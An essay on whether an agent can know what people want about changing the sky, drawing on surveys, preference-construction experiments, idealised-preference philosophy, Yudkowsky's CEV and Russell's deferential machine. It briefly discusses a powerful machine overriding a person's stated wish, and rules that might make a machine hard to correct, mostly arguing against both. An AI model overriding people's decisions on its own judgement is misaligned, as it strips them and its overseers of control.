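An agent that asks people about each small change separately can collect 50,000 honest answers of "I don't mind" and still end up with a sky that everybody objects to, so it has to ask about the total. The Outer Space Institute's poll at least did this, by asking about the number of satellites rather than any particular one.

Averages also obscure the effect on people in the beam. For them, a single mirror would be the brightest thing in the night sky for the minutes it took to pass. The American Astronomical Society (2026) disputed the company's claim that the inconvenience would be trivial, because even one such source can saturate the detector of a modern telescope. In a statement quoted by The Space Review, the society also pointed out that, by the FCC's reasoning, if the effects of one mirror are outside the agency's authority, the effects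 of 50,000 will be too. The combined effect might therefore never come before anyone with the authority to consider it.

### The air above a chicken farm

The legal history of the air suggests some caution even where people did state a view. For centuries, lawyers in England and America repeated a Latin maxim that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens. An agent that searched the archives in 1900 to find out whether it could fly over people's farms would have found an unusually clear statement that the sky above them belonged to the landowners.

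Landowners' claim to the air above their property turned out to mean very little once aeroplanes arrived. Congress had already opened the higher airspace to the public when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Causby* in 1946. Thomas Lee Causby raised chickens near an airfield in North Carolina, and military aircraft landing there passed 83 feet above his property and 67 feet above his house. About 150 of his chickens died, many by flying into the walls in fright. His family slept badly, and he had to give up the business.

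The Court held that the government had taken part of his property and owed him compensation, since a landowner is entitled to at least as much of the air as he can occupy or use in connection with the land. But it said the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", because otherwise every flight across the country would expose the airline to countless trespass suits.

Causby cared about his chickens and his sleep, but there is no sign that he cared about aircraft at 10,000 feet. Most landowners seem to have felt the same way. Their claim to the air up to the heavens had mainly served to settle quarrels over things like overhanging eaves and branches, and nobody had needed to work out whether they wanted the air higher up. When the question came up, people found either that they didn't care about the upper air or that they cared more about being able to fly.

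Some of this may not have been indifference. People were offered aeroplanes in exchange, and someone can mind a loss and still think the exchange worthwhile. But the case does show that a preference recorded while a thing was out of reach can be nearly as poor a guide as no recorded preference, because the maxim was easy to repeat when no one could test it.

The American Astronomical Society has since made a similar argument to the FCC, saying that light from an orbiting mirror could trespass on the property of people who never ordered it. Reflect Orbital replied that the light would be no brighter than moonlight at ground level, and that anyone who considered it a trespass should go to civil court.

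### Ashes on the Moon

In January 1998 NASA launched Lunar Prospector, which carried some of the ashes of the planetary geologist Eugene Shoemaker and eventually crashed into the Moon. Albert Hale, then president of the Navajo Nation, protested. The Moon is sacred to the Navajo, who consider leaving human remains there a desecration. NASA apologised and promised to consult the Navajo before doing anything similar again.

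The issue arose again with Peregrine, a private lander due to take human remains to the Moon for two companies that sell space burials. Buu Nygren, the Navajo president at the time, asked NASA to delay the launch. NASA had paid for some of the scientific instruments on board, but said it had no control over what else a private company chose to carry. Peregrine took off on 8 January 2024, developed a propellant leak and burned up in the Earth's atmosphere without reaching the Moon.

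This is the clearest case of a latent preference of these examples. The Moon's place in Navajo belief is far older than spaceflight, and the objection follows directly from it. Nobody made the objection in 1898 because nobody could have put human remains on the Moon. An agent that searched the archives for a Navajo rule against lunar burial would have found none, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that the Navajo had no view. It could have predicted the protest by looking for what they thought about the Moon.

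The case also bears on whether anyone cares about such things apart from their effects. A few grams of ash would not have altered the Moon's light or the tides, and no one on Earth could have seen the difference. The physical change was far smaller than anything Reflect Orbital plans, but the objection was at least as serious. Navajo tradition also places great weight on avoiding contact with the dead, so the objection may be only partly about the Moon. And a president's protest can't establish what each member of a nation of some 400,000 people feels. But it is enough to show that people can care about the heavens for reasons other than crops, sleep and telescopes.

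Some objections to change in the sky are deeper than others. The Navajo had a settled view of what the Moon is, while the postman has no such view of Venus.

### Forbidding changes to the weather

The weather started to become changeable in 1946, when a researcher at General Electric dropped dry ice into a cloud over Massachusetts and made it snow. People turned out to have many preferences about it. When New York City seeded clouds over the Catskills in 1950 to fill its reservoirs, the owners of a resort sued to stop it and lost. Some years later, Texas ranchers sued pilots who were seeding clouds to protect other people's crops from hail. The ranchers believed the flights were reducing their rainfall, and they won an injunction.

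It had always been clear that the resort owners wanted dry weekends and the city wanted water, but now one of them could get its way at the other's expense.

The recent bans are harder to interpret. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 against releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025, and Florida made the offense a felony. One could read these laws as showing that people want the weather left alone.

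I doubt that many legislators asked their constituents what weather they wanted, but the laws do reflect some public views. Part of the support came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the theory that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals being secretly sprayed on the public. They were objecting to poison and secrecy, and would presumably object just as much if the spraying had no effect on the weather. Other supporters had real proposals in mind, such as cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and surveys measure opinion on those more directly. People can also want no one to control the weather without preferring the weather as it is, since someone who complains about every summer may still not want the state government or a neighbour to control the next one.

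Meanwhile, Utah and Idaho pay for cloud seeding to increase their snow, while Florida has banned it. Cloud seeding is useful to farmers in dry states, but Florida mostly has no need for it. An agent trying to learn what "people" want from the weather would therefore reach different conclusions in different states. The bans are best read as preferences about who may change the weather and how. Some of those are old preferences about poison and government, and others probably formed during the campaigns for the laws.

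### An orbit that did change

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one named Didymos. The mission, DART, tested whether we could deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. Before the collision, Dimorphos took just under 12 hours to orbit Didymos, and the collision shortened this by about half an hour. It was the first time people had measurably changed the orbit of a natural object on purpose.

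Hardly anybody seems to have minded when NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022 and changed its orbit. Experts had worried for decades that a technique for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and some have since studied where the debris from the collision will go, but these are concerns about safety. Any campaign to preserve Dimorphos's old orbit for its own sake attracted very little attention.

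The lack of complaints about changing the orbit of Dimorphos should carry more weight than the silence of the Athenians. NASA had announced the mission years in advance and broadcast the impact live, so many people knew that an orbit was about to change and had time to object. They were more like a household that leaves its thermostat alone. Most of them were probably indifferent to the path of Dimorphos.

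The public's calm about DART fits other explanations too. Somebody who wants wild things left alone might have preferred to leave the orbit as it was but decided that protecting the Earth mattered more. Many others will have watched the impact, enjoyed it and never asked themselves whether they minded about the orbit. Dimorphos is also an easy case, because it is only about 160 metres across, nobody can see it without a telescope, and very few people had heard of it before NASA decided to hit it. Unlike Venus, it had no place in poetry, navigation or religion, so an agent that wanted to move Venus could not take the reaction to DART as evidence that people wouldn't mind.

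## Does asking people reveal a preference or create one?

If an interviewer asked people whether they would mind having Venus moved, nearly everyone would give an answer. But some of them may have had no view until they were asked, and their answers would show only what they say when a stranger asks them about Venus.

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this worry in 1964. Researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive surveys, and 50% would have done so if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

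People's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If people had simply been changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further apart over time. For example, if everyone had a 35 per cent chance of switching sides between interviews, 65 per cent would repeat their first answer after two years but only about 55 per cent would after four (0.65² + 0.35², since someone who switches twice returns to their first answer).

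Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and most of the rest answered more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes. In the simplest version of his model, a fraction s of people never change their answer and everyone else tosses a coin each time, so the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 65 per cent, s is 0.3. The model best fitted the answers to a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. Converse thought fewer than 20 per cent of people had a real opinion on that question.

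Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern among people whose opinions never changed, because someone near the middle may answer either way depending on how they read the wording that day. Converse could partly answer this objection, because people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions about it. This is discouraging for an agent asking people about planets, since hardly anyone brings up Jupiter's orbit unprompted.

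### The Public Affairs Act and the World Space Agency

In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published a study in which they asked Americans about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. According to HuffPost, 20 to 40 per cent of people in their surveys gave opinions on laws that were invented or almost unknown. In one experiment, the share giving an opinion on the Act fell from 24 to 4 per cent when interviewers offered "haven't thought much about this issue" as an answer.

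HuffPost and the polling company YouGov later repeated the question online, with "unsure" as an option, and 15 per cent gave an opinion. They told another group that President Obama wanted to repeal the Act, and 39 per cent of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3 per cent of Democrats. They told a third group that the Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, and 28 per cent of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4 per cent of Republicans. Many people might likewise form an opinion about moving Venus within hours if a famous politician supported it.

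Questions about real laws can produce similar results. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes experiments on the USA Patriot Act, which the public knew little about. Small changes to the wording and response options greatly altered the opinions people reported.

Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany whether they thought well or badly of various organisations, six of them invented. Half the sample had a "don't know" button. The other half could avoid answering only by clicking "continue", and nobody told them they could. For the World Space Agency, 59 per cent gave an opinion without the button and 21 per cent with it. For the Environmental Court, the figures were about 85 and 63 per cent.

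Researchers disagree about what people are doing when they answer such questions. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, concluded from a British survey that people try to work out what the question probably means and then answer according to their party loyalties. If so, an opinion about an imaginary law is still evidence of other attitudes, such as how far the person trusts the government. Andersen and colleagues found that people took about three seconds per question, and that those who answered faster were more likely to give an opinion on something that didn't exist. They think most were just trying to get through the survey. But more people had opinions about the Environmental Court than about the Herbert-Schmaar Foundation, whose name gives no clue to what it does, so they were reading the words.

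The agent can't tell from the speed of these answers whether they reflect a latent preference. The woman who wants wild things left alone has one about Venus and can answer in a second or so, but so can someone who only wants to finish the survey. To distinguish them, the agent could ask each of them for a reason, and then ask again in a month.

### Two bets and a bottle of wine

The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the way they do it depends on the form of the question. In an experiment he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein in a Las Vegas casino in the 1970s, gamblers compared two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average.

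Gamblers chose the safer and the riskier bet about equally often. But when they were asked for their lowest selling price for each bet, nearly nine in ten of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to think about the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they set a price. An agent that asked Nadia which sky she would choose, and then what each was worth to her, might get opposite rankings on the same afternoon.

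The prices people say they would pay are also easy to influence. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments on this. In the best known, business students wrote down the last two digits of their Social Security numbers and said whether they would pay that many dollars for a bottle of wine and several other products. They then stated the most they would pay. HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, Ariely's own account, puts the class at 55 students. Those with numbers in the lowest fifth priced one wine at $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth at $27.91, according to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*.

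Each student's prices were still higher for better products. Anyone who compared only those prices would have thought the students knew what they wanted, although a random number had set the whole scale. Later experimenters, including Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in 2012, found much weaker effects with other goods, so the threefold difference is probably near the top of the range.

The experiment doesn't show that the students had no preferences about wine. Presumably none of them would have refused the bottle at ten cents or paid a thousand dollars for it. Their preferences may have been incomplete, with a range of prices at which they couldn't say whether they would rather have the wine or the money. The random number could then have determined which price in that range they gave. Nadia has a similar range, $500 wide, for the two skies. If an interviewer insisted on a single figure, the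 first number the interviewer mentioned could easily determine which one she gave.

### Practice and feedback

The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, holds that people already have preferences and find them through experience. In his account, people facing an unfamiliar task act on impulse and contradict themselves. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices become more stable, and eventually they also take into account that other people choose sensibly.

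In many experiments, people who have just received a mug demand about twice as much to sell it as others will pay to buy one, which suggests that owning the mug makes them like it more. The gap disappeared in a 2005 study by Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who trained people in the pricing procedure, let them practise for money and kept their answers anonymous.

Evidence from other experiments is less encouraging. Ariely and colleagues found that experience of a good did not reduce the effect of an arbitrary starting number. In repeated auctions that Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported in 2003, people's bids drifted towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds. The bidders became more consistent, as Plott would predict, but partly by copying the market.

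Stable answers therefore fit either view. A better test would randomly assign people to different starting numbers or wordings, then give everyone the same practice. If people are discovering preferences they already have, the groups' answers should converge. If people are constructing their preferences, the groups' answers should stay apart, even though each person is consistent, or should follow whatever prices the experimenter shows them.

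Plott's conditions are easier to meet for mugs than for planets, because people can practise trading mugs several times in an hour and find out how they feel about the result. A planetarium could give Nadia some of this practice for the night sky by letting her switch between tonight's stars and the same stars behind 50,000 mirrors. Convergence among visitors would still be weak evidence of a preference they already had if they had all heard the same commentary, because one persuasive guide can give them all the same new preference. The agent would learn more from two planetariums, one run by Reflect Orbital and the other by DarkSky.

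Jupiter's new orbit would look the same from a back garden, so visitors could judge it only by their thoughts about it, which are what the agent was trying to measure.

### Paying for places one will never visit

In 1967, the economist John Krutilla pointed out in *Conservation Reconsidered* that some people are glad to know wilderness exists even though they would be appalled to find themselves in it. Economists came to call this existence value. Someone who wanted Jupiter left alone, regardless of any effect on their own life, would be placing existence value on it.

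Economists measure existence value with surveys because people's behaviour reveals little of it. People who never visit a place, for example, spend nothing on getting there. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues described to about a thousand Americans a plan for escort ships that would prevent another such spill for ten years. They asked each person whether they would vote for the plan if it meant paying a one-off tax, and varied the amount from person to person. The share voting yes fell as the tax rose, and the researchers estimated that half of households would pay at least $31. They multiplied this by about 91 million households to get a total of $2.8 billion.

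A survey could ask people what they would pay to protect Jupiter, but their answers may hardly depend on how much they are protecting, which economists call the embedding problem. In a 1993 study funded by Exxon, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had suggested in 1992 that people answering such questions are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, and would pay about as much for one good cause as for another.

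Defenders of the surveys replied that the bird questionnaire was poor. It also told people that the birds were "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent" of the population, which all sound like similarly small shares. Carson reviewed the literature in 1997 and found that in most studies people offered more money for a larger benefit. People can also reasonably care a good deal about saving some wilderness and less about each additional piece.

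Critics such as Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman replied that the amounts should also rise by enough. If people really want each additional piece less, the amount they would pay for the first piece, plus the amount they would pay for the second once they have the first, should equal the amount they would pay for both together. People's answers have failed this test too.

This is a serious problem if the agent needs a price. It could make the price of keeping the planets where they are look high by asking about them one at a time, or low by asking about them all together. The problem is smaller if the agent only wants to know whether people care. Someone who offers $80 whether the number of birds is 2,000 or 200,000 has given a useless price per bird, but has still shown that they care about birds drowning, provided they weren't just being agreeable.

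### Asking the world about dimming the Sun

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would let people change the temperature of the whole planet, and most people have barely heard of it, so it is a good case for studying how consulting people can affect their preferences.

In an early survey, Mercer, Keith and Sharp (2011) questioned 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Only 8 per cent correctly defined "geoengineering", but 45 per cent correctly defined "climate engineering", which means the same thing. Many of those who defined the second term correctly had presumably worked it out from the words, much as the Germans did with the Environmental Court. People strongly supported research into the technology, but were less supportive and less certain about using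 it.

In *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies*, Baum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries and 19 languages about solar geoengineering and ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. People in the Global South, broadly the poorer countries, were more favourable than people in the Global North. They were younger on average, felt more urgency about climate change and were more exposed to it, which helped to explain the difference, especially for solar geoengineering. They also worried more that these technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that solar geoengineering would distribute its risks unfairly between rich and poor countries.

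People with more to fear from heat were keener on cooling, as we would expect if they were drawing on concerns they already had. If people had answered at random, the average answers in Kenya and Germany would have been the same. *Climate beliefs, climate technologies and transformation pathways* (Fritz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) also examined how people's existing beliefs about climate change affect their view of the new technologies, using a survey in 22 countries and 44 focus groups.

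But an orderly average can hide many people with no view. Irvine, in *Landmark study shows the Global South is more supportive of SRM geoengineering*, reports that support for spraying particles into the stratosphere averaged 3.11 in the Global North. On the scale used, 1 meant "strictly reject", 3 "neither support nor reject" and 5 "fully support". An average of 3.11 could come from 89 people in 100 choosing 3 and 11 choosing 4, or from 52 choosing 5, 47 choosing 1 and one choosing 4. A person who chose 3 might be indifferent, torn as Nadia is, or thinking about the question for the first time.

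Irvine also picks out one leading question in a survey he otherwise thinks very balanced. The question was about a ban or moratorium on "technologies deemed risky", wording that encourages people to see them as risky.

### Three hours in Newcastle

When people know little about a subject, researchers can give them time to discuss it. Macnaghten and Szerszynski, in *Living the Global Social Experiment* (2013), ran seven eight-person discussion groups in Durham, Newcastle and London. The groups included gardeners, engineers, outdoor workers and mothers of young children. Each group met for three hours. Participants had agreed to talk about "global issues" and heard nothing about geoengineering for the first 70 minutes.

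The researchers first presented solar geoengineering as its supporters do, as a way to buy time while countries cut their emissions. They then introduced the views of environmental groups, followed by the history of attempts to control the weather, including military ones, and asked people to imagine living in a world that used the technology.

Some people began as cautious supporters. Michael, one of the engineers, saw no reason not to try something that might gain 20 or 25 years. By the end, most of them had become much more sceptical. They doubted that scientists could foresee the side effects, that tests could show much without full deployment, or that governments that couldn't agree on emissions would agree on this. One of the mothers said that everyone would be "the lab rats". One man feared that China would serve its own interests and leave north-east England ten degrees colder.

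There is some evidence that the discussion uncovered people's preferences rather than produced them. They had expressed distrust of governments and climate science before anyone mentioned geoengineering, and later used the same distrust to argue against it. They were working out what their existing views implied about geoengineering, which was new to them.

But every group heard the case for geoengineering first and the military history later, so we can't tell whether they would have ended up as sceptical if the order had been reversed. Running half the groups in reverse order would have helped to settle this. Macnaghten and Szerszynski accept that some readers will think the framing unduly shaped the responses, and reply that they needed the extra material to open up the debate. They also report that earlier discussions, which used different material, had found cautious support for limited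 research. We would expect that difference if the material influenced people's views.

The groups talked about who would be in charge of cooling the Earth, whether it would work and whether anyone could opt out, but hardly at all about what temperature they wanted. An agent that listened to them would have learned mostly about how to behave if it meant to cool the Earth.

### Chang on hard choices

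For Ruth Chang, creating a preference by asking about it can be the right outcome, rather than the fault in measurement it has seemed so far. In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, Chang (2025) applies to the design of artificial systems her idea that two options can be on a par, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equal. When options are on a par, more information may not help, because there is nothing left to find out. A person can then commit to one option, which Chang believes gives it a value for them that it didn't have before, or they can drift, choosing one without committing to it.

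Chang wants a machine to label such a case a hard choice and pass it to people. In her example, a hiring program rates two candidates as on a par: Arun, who is highly productive, and Bing, a creative colleague who works well with others. The committee discusses them and commits to productivity. The program then gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee drifts towards Arun without committing to productivity, the program records that he won but leaves the weights alone.

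The committee has to actually commit, because the extra value doesn't exist until it does. Even a machine that could predict the decision perfectly would have to wait for it. For example, an agent certain that Nadia's town would choose the dark sky would still have to let the town choose.

This answer is attractive for people like Nadia, who have thought about both skies and can't rank them. It fits the postman less well because he has never compared Venus's two positions. The agent would first have to get him to think about them, which would bring back all the problems with wording and starting numbers. Chang also says little about what happens when people commit in opposite directions. A hiring committee can argue until it decides, but half the town may commit to darkness and the other half to street lighting, and they all share one sky.

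A commitment may also be hard to tell from an accident. On Chang's view, a person who has committed to something has different reasons from then on, so we might look for consistency in what they do later. But the students who priced the wine were also consistent, even though their Social Security numbers had influenced their prices. Anyone who controls how the question is put could produce something that looks like a commitment, and the more powerful an agent is, the less it should trust an answer it helped shape.

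Chang would probably reject the terms of this discussion, because she thinks machines should follow human values and that preferences matter only as far as they reflect those values. But the advice to leave hard choices to people doesn't depend on that view, or on the idea that commitment creates value. An agent could adopt it simply because people mind having such choices made for them. Chang admits that consulting people so often would make some systems too slow to be useful, and thinks that may be as it should be.

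### What a fair consultation would need

People need balanced information before they answer, which is difficult for one author to write. It would be better to have supporters and opponents of a change each prepare their own material, and to randomize which side people hear first. If the order changes the result, the agent has learned that many people hadn't made up their minds.

The agent should also ask more than once, some weeks apart and in different words. The Converse data suggest at least three interviews, because two aren't enough to tell people who are slowly changing their minds from people who are guessing.

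People must be able to answer that they have no view, and this option must be separate from indifference and indecision and as easy to choose as yes or no. The agent must also decide how to count these answers before it sees the results. If 40 people in 100 want a brighter sky, 30 don't and 30 have no view, leaving out the last group turns 40 per cent support into a 57 per cent majority.

Someone also has to answer for people the agent can't ask, such as babies, people no interviewer can reach and people not yet born. Baum and colleagues warn that when nobody knows what the public thinks, others will speak on its behalf, particularly in the Global South, and may misrepresent its views. A minimum rule would be to record people who can't be asked as not having answered, never as indifferent. The agent can assume they will want to be warm and fed, but it can't assume anything about what kind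 of sky they would prefer.

If the change is slow enough, the agent can ask at least some of them later. Korycansky and colleagues' scheme for moving the Earth leaves thousands of years between passes, so the agent could consult whoever was alive before each one. As with the mirrors, it would have to ask them about the whole journey every time.

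## Should the answer come from idealised judgement or from people themselves?

An agent that can't get a reliable answer from the postman might try to work out his idealised preference, which is what he would say about Venus if he knew all the relevant facts and had plenty of time to think. Or it could tell him and everyone else that the decision is theirs, and do whatever they decide.

If he already loves Venus, he will want it left alone whether the agent predicts his answer or waits for it. The choice between predicting and waiting matters a good deal if he has no preference yet, because the agent would be predicting an attitude that doesn't exist and that might turn out differently depending on what the agent imagines him learning first.

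### The fully informed adviser

People often want things by mistake. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. We could ask what he would want if he were fully informed, but a fully informed person may have different needs. A woman going to the cinema needs to look up the times, while a fully informed version of her would already know them and have no wish to. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed version would advise the actual person to want. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and reasoned without error.

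David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines our values more generally as whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He noted that this raises further questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Lewis required the person judging to have a completely accurate imagination, but not every true belief. Someone judging Reflect Orbital's mirrors by this standard wouldn't need to know each one's orbit, but would need to imagine accurately what it is like to stand under all 50,000.

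These accounts seem well suited to people who have never expressed a view. Sobel points out that a man who has never tasted pineapple, and has no desire for it, may still be better off eating some, because he would love it if he tried it. Similarly, an agent may be able to work out which sky the postman would like even though he has never said.

The philosopher David Enoch, whose objection Sobel discusses, asks why anyone who thinks that desires create value should want to improve the desires first. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to match. If the watch determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. A latent preference is like the correct time, since it exists whether or not the agent reads it properly. But the agent needs help with unformed preferences, which don't yet exist to be read, so it is unclear what the agent would be getting right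 by informing the postman.

Sobel answers that idealised judgement would get right what each option is like. Someone who wants a bright sky but imagines it wrongly wants only the sky they imagine, and we can correct their idea of it without assuming that either sky is better. I think this is a good reason to inform people, but it ensures only that the postman judges the real skies, and he could still judge them in more than one way.

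### Two years under two skies

Sobel had himself criticised full-information accounts in 1994. The idealised adviser in these accounts needs to know accurately what every life the person could lead would be like, but living one life can make it impossible to appreciate another. For example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. The same is probably true of a first clear view of the Milky Way.

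Suppose the agent simulates two versions of the postman, neither of whom starts with a view about the night sky. One spends a year in a desert village with no lights and learns the constellations, then spends a year in a town under the mirrors, where he misses the stars. The other starts in the town, where he gets used to playing football at ten at night and seeing his friends' faces on the way home. When he moves to the village, he finds it gloomy. Both have lived under both skies and know the same facts about them, but the first has come to value darkness and the second light.

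We can see what went wrong in a small model that scores each version of him, positive if he prefers darkness and negative if he prefers light. The first sky he lives under moves his score 3 points towards preferring it. The second moves it back by only 1, because he compares it with the one he already loves. Starting in the village gives 3 − 1 = 2, and starting in the town gives −3 + 1 = −2. The average is 0, which an agent might report as indifference even though neither version is indifferent.

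One way to remove the effect of order is to erase the postman's memory of the first year before the second begins, and restore it at the end. As crazy88 explains it, Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life isn't much like living it. The process might drive the postman mad, and when the memories return he has to judge both years from a new outlook, which may be a poor guide to either.

Connie Rosati raised related doubts in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubted that the actual person need care what her adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her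 is obsessed with it. If full information would turn the postman into a passionate astronomer, the real postman could fairly ask why that should matter to him.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible, and that her arguments don't apply if the adviser need only know everything the person is capable of knowing. This makes the adviser more believable, but it doesn't help with the two postmen, because both learned only things a postman could learn.

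### A parliament of postmen

Crazy88 prefers a proposal inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The agent simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade in a parliament. No version has to hold all the experiences at once or lose any memories. Trading could also help with the sky, because people who love darkness might accept mirrors over the town in exchange for none over the desert.

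But somebody has to choose the members. If 60 of the 100 versions began in the village, they vote 60 to 40 for a dark sky, and if 60 began in the town, they vote 60 to 40 against it. An agent that chose the members would therefore also be choosing the outcome, perhaps without noticing.

It would be better not to insist on a winner every time. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's argument, suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. This fits the method that gave Nadia several scores instead of one. Each well-informed version of the postman supplies a score, and the agent attributes a preference to him only when they all agree. Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis, which the same post describes, offers the more modest defence that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being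 perfectly precise. That would let the agent tolerate a few dissenters, but not an even split.

A commenter on crazy88's post, apparently the artificial intelligence writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, offers another reply to Sobel. He doubts that someone who has lived a life is always the best judge of it, since a heroin addict may think heroin a wonderful idea. He thinks an adviser should instead judge possible futures by the person's present values. This is sensible for heroin, because most of us already have values that count against addiction. But the postman's present values may have too little bearing on the sky to settle anything, and the commenter admits that order effects lead into "much thornier territory".

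### Spread, muddle and distance

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies this kind of idealisation to humanity as a whole and proposes the result as a goal for an extremely powerful artificial intelligence. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes then agreed.

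Railton was saying what a person's good consists in, so a single case with no clear answer is a problem for his account. As crazy88 observes, Yudkowsky was instead describing a way for a machine to find out roughly what people value, which can be useful even if it sometimes fails, provided the machine detects the failures.

Yudkowsky has three terms for the ways extrapolating a person's wishes can fail. *Spread* is unpredictability, where the extrapolation gives several likely answers, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he will reject the banana if he gets one and complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to his present self. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need a long education before agreeing, and at a long distance he would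 find the wish incomprehensible.

The postman is a case of spread, because he is equally likely to end up wanting either sky. He would be muddled if he were going to complain either way, about the missing stars with the mirrors or about the dark streets without them. Nadia leaves the two skies unranked, but she needn't be muddled, because that doesn't mean she would reject whichever one she got. Many people would object to the mirrors as soon as they learned that most of the stars would disappear, so the distance to that wish is short. The distance is at least medium for a wish that the postman would reach only after studying astronomy for ten years.

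The agent then has to combine people. Yudkowsky doesn't count heads: a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the people we would become after a very long extrapolation had an 80 per cent chance of treasuring cheesecake, for reasons we can't now understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy what there is. Replace cheesecake with Jupiter's present orbit and the advice is to leave it alone without going to any expense to protect it. (Later in the essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might suit a good place to live better than the machine's starting design, where they could make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.)

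Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, suggests that nearly everyone, after extrapolation, might want not to be turned into paperclips. People would presumably also agree on wanting to be warm and fed. They are much less likely to all agree on how bright the night sky should be. The blog post *CEV: Coherence versus Extrapolation* argues that agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates. A commenter on the post would rather combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards, but many people have no wishes about the sky to combine.

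### When the agent shouldn't guess

Yudkowsky says that in such cases the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. If humanity's course depends on decisions that people haven't made, the machine should keep their options open and wait.

The agent could simulate the postman a hundred times, varying which sky he lives under first, for how long, and who explains the mirrors to him. If 97 versions want darkness, it has a fair idea of his idealised preference. If 52 do, it should return no verdict, because a slightly different set of simulations could have produced 48. It should also return no verdict if he would regret either outcome, or if the only versions with a clear view have reasons he couldn't follow even after they were explained. Even a clear verdict for him doesn't settle what to do if the people who share his sky have equally clear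 and opposite verdicts.

The agent's report must distinguish "no verdict" from "indifferent", because the postman has given the agent permission to choose only if he is indifferent.

Another danger is that a government or company will claim people would want its project if they understood it. Yudkowsky thought that a helpful human shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky made an exception for machines as powerful as a genie, since a genie that warns Fred and then grants him a fatal wish hasn't helped him. This is a good argument against always doing what people say, but it depends on the wish being fatal, and an agent that overruled a town's objections to a brighter sky could not plausibly claim to be saving lives.

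Someone also has to choose how to idealise. *On the limits of idealized values* lists some candidates, including full information, vivid imagination, and negotiation between different perspectives. These may give different answers, and the essay concludes, "Ultimately, it's on you." If so, the agent can't make the decision for the postman by simulating him, because he would still have to choose which simulation represents him.

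### Russell's deferential machine

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also starts from ignorance about what people want, but he gives people a larger part in resolving it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as its main evidence about them. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, because a person who reaches for the off switch probably knows something about their own preferences that the machine doesn't.

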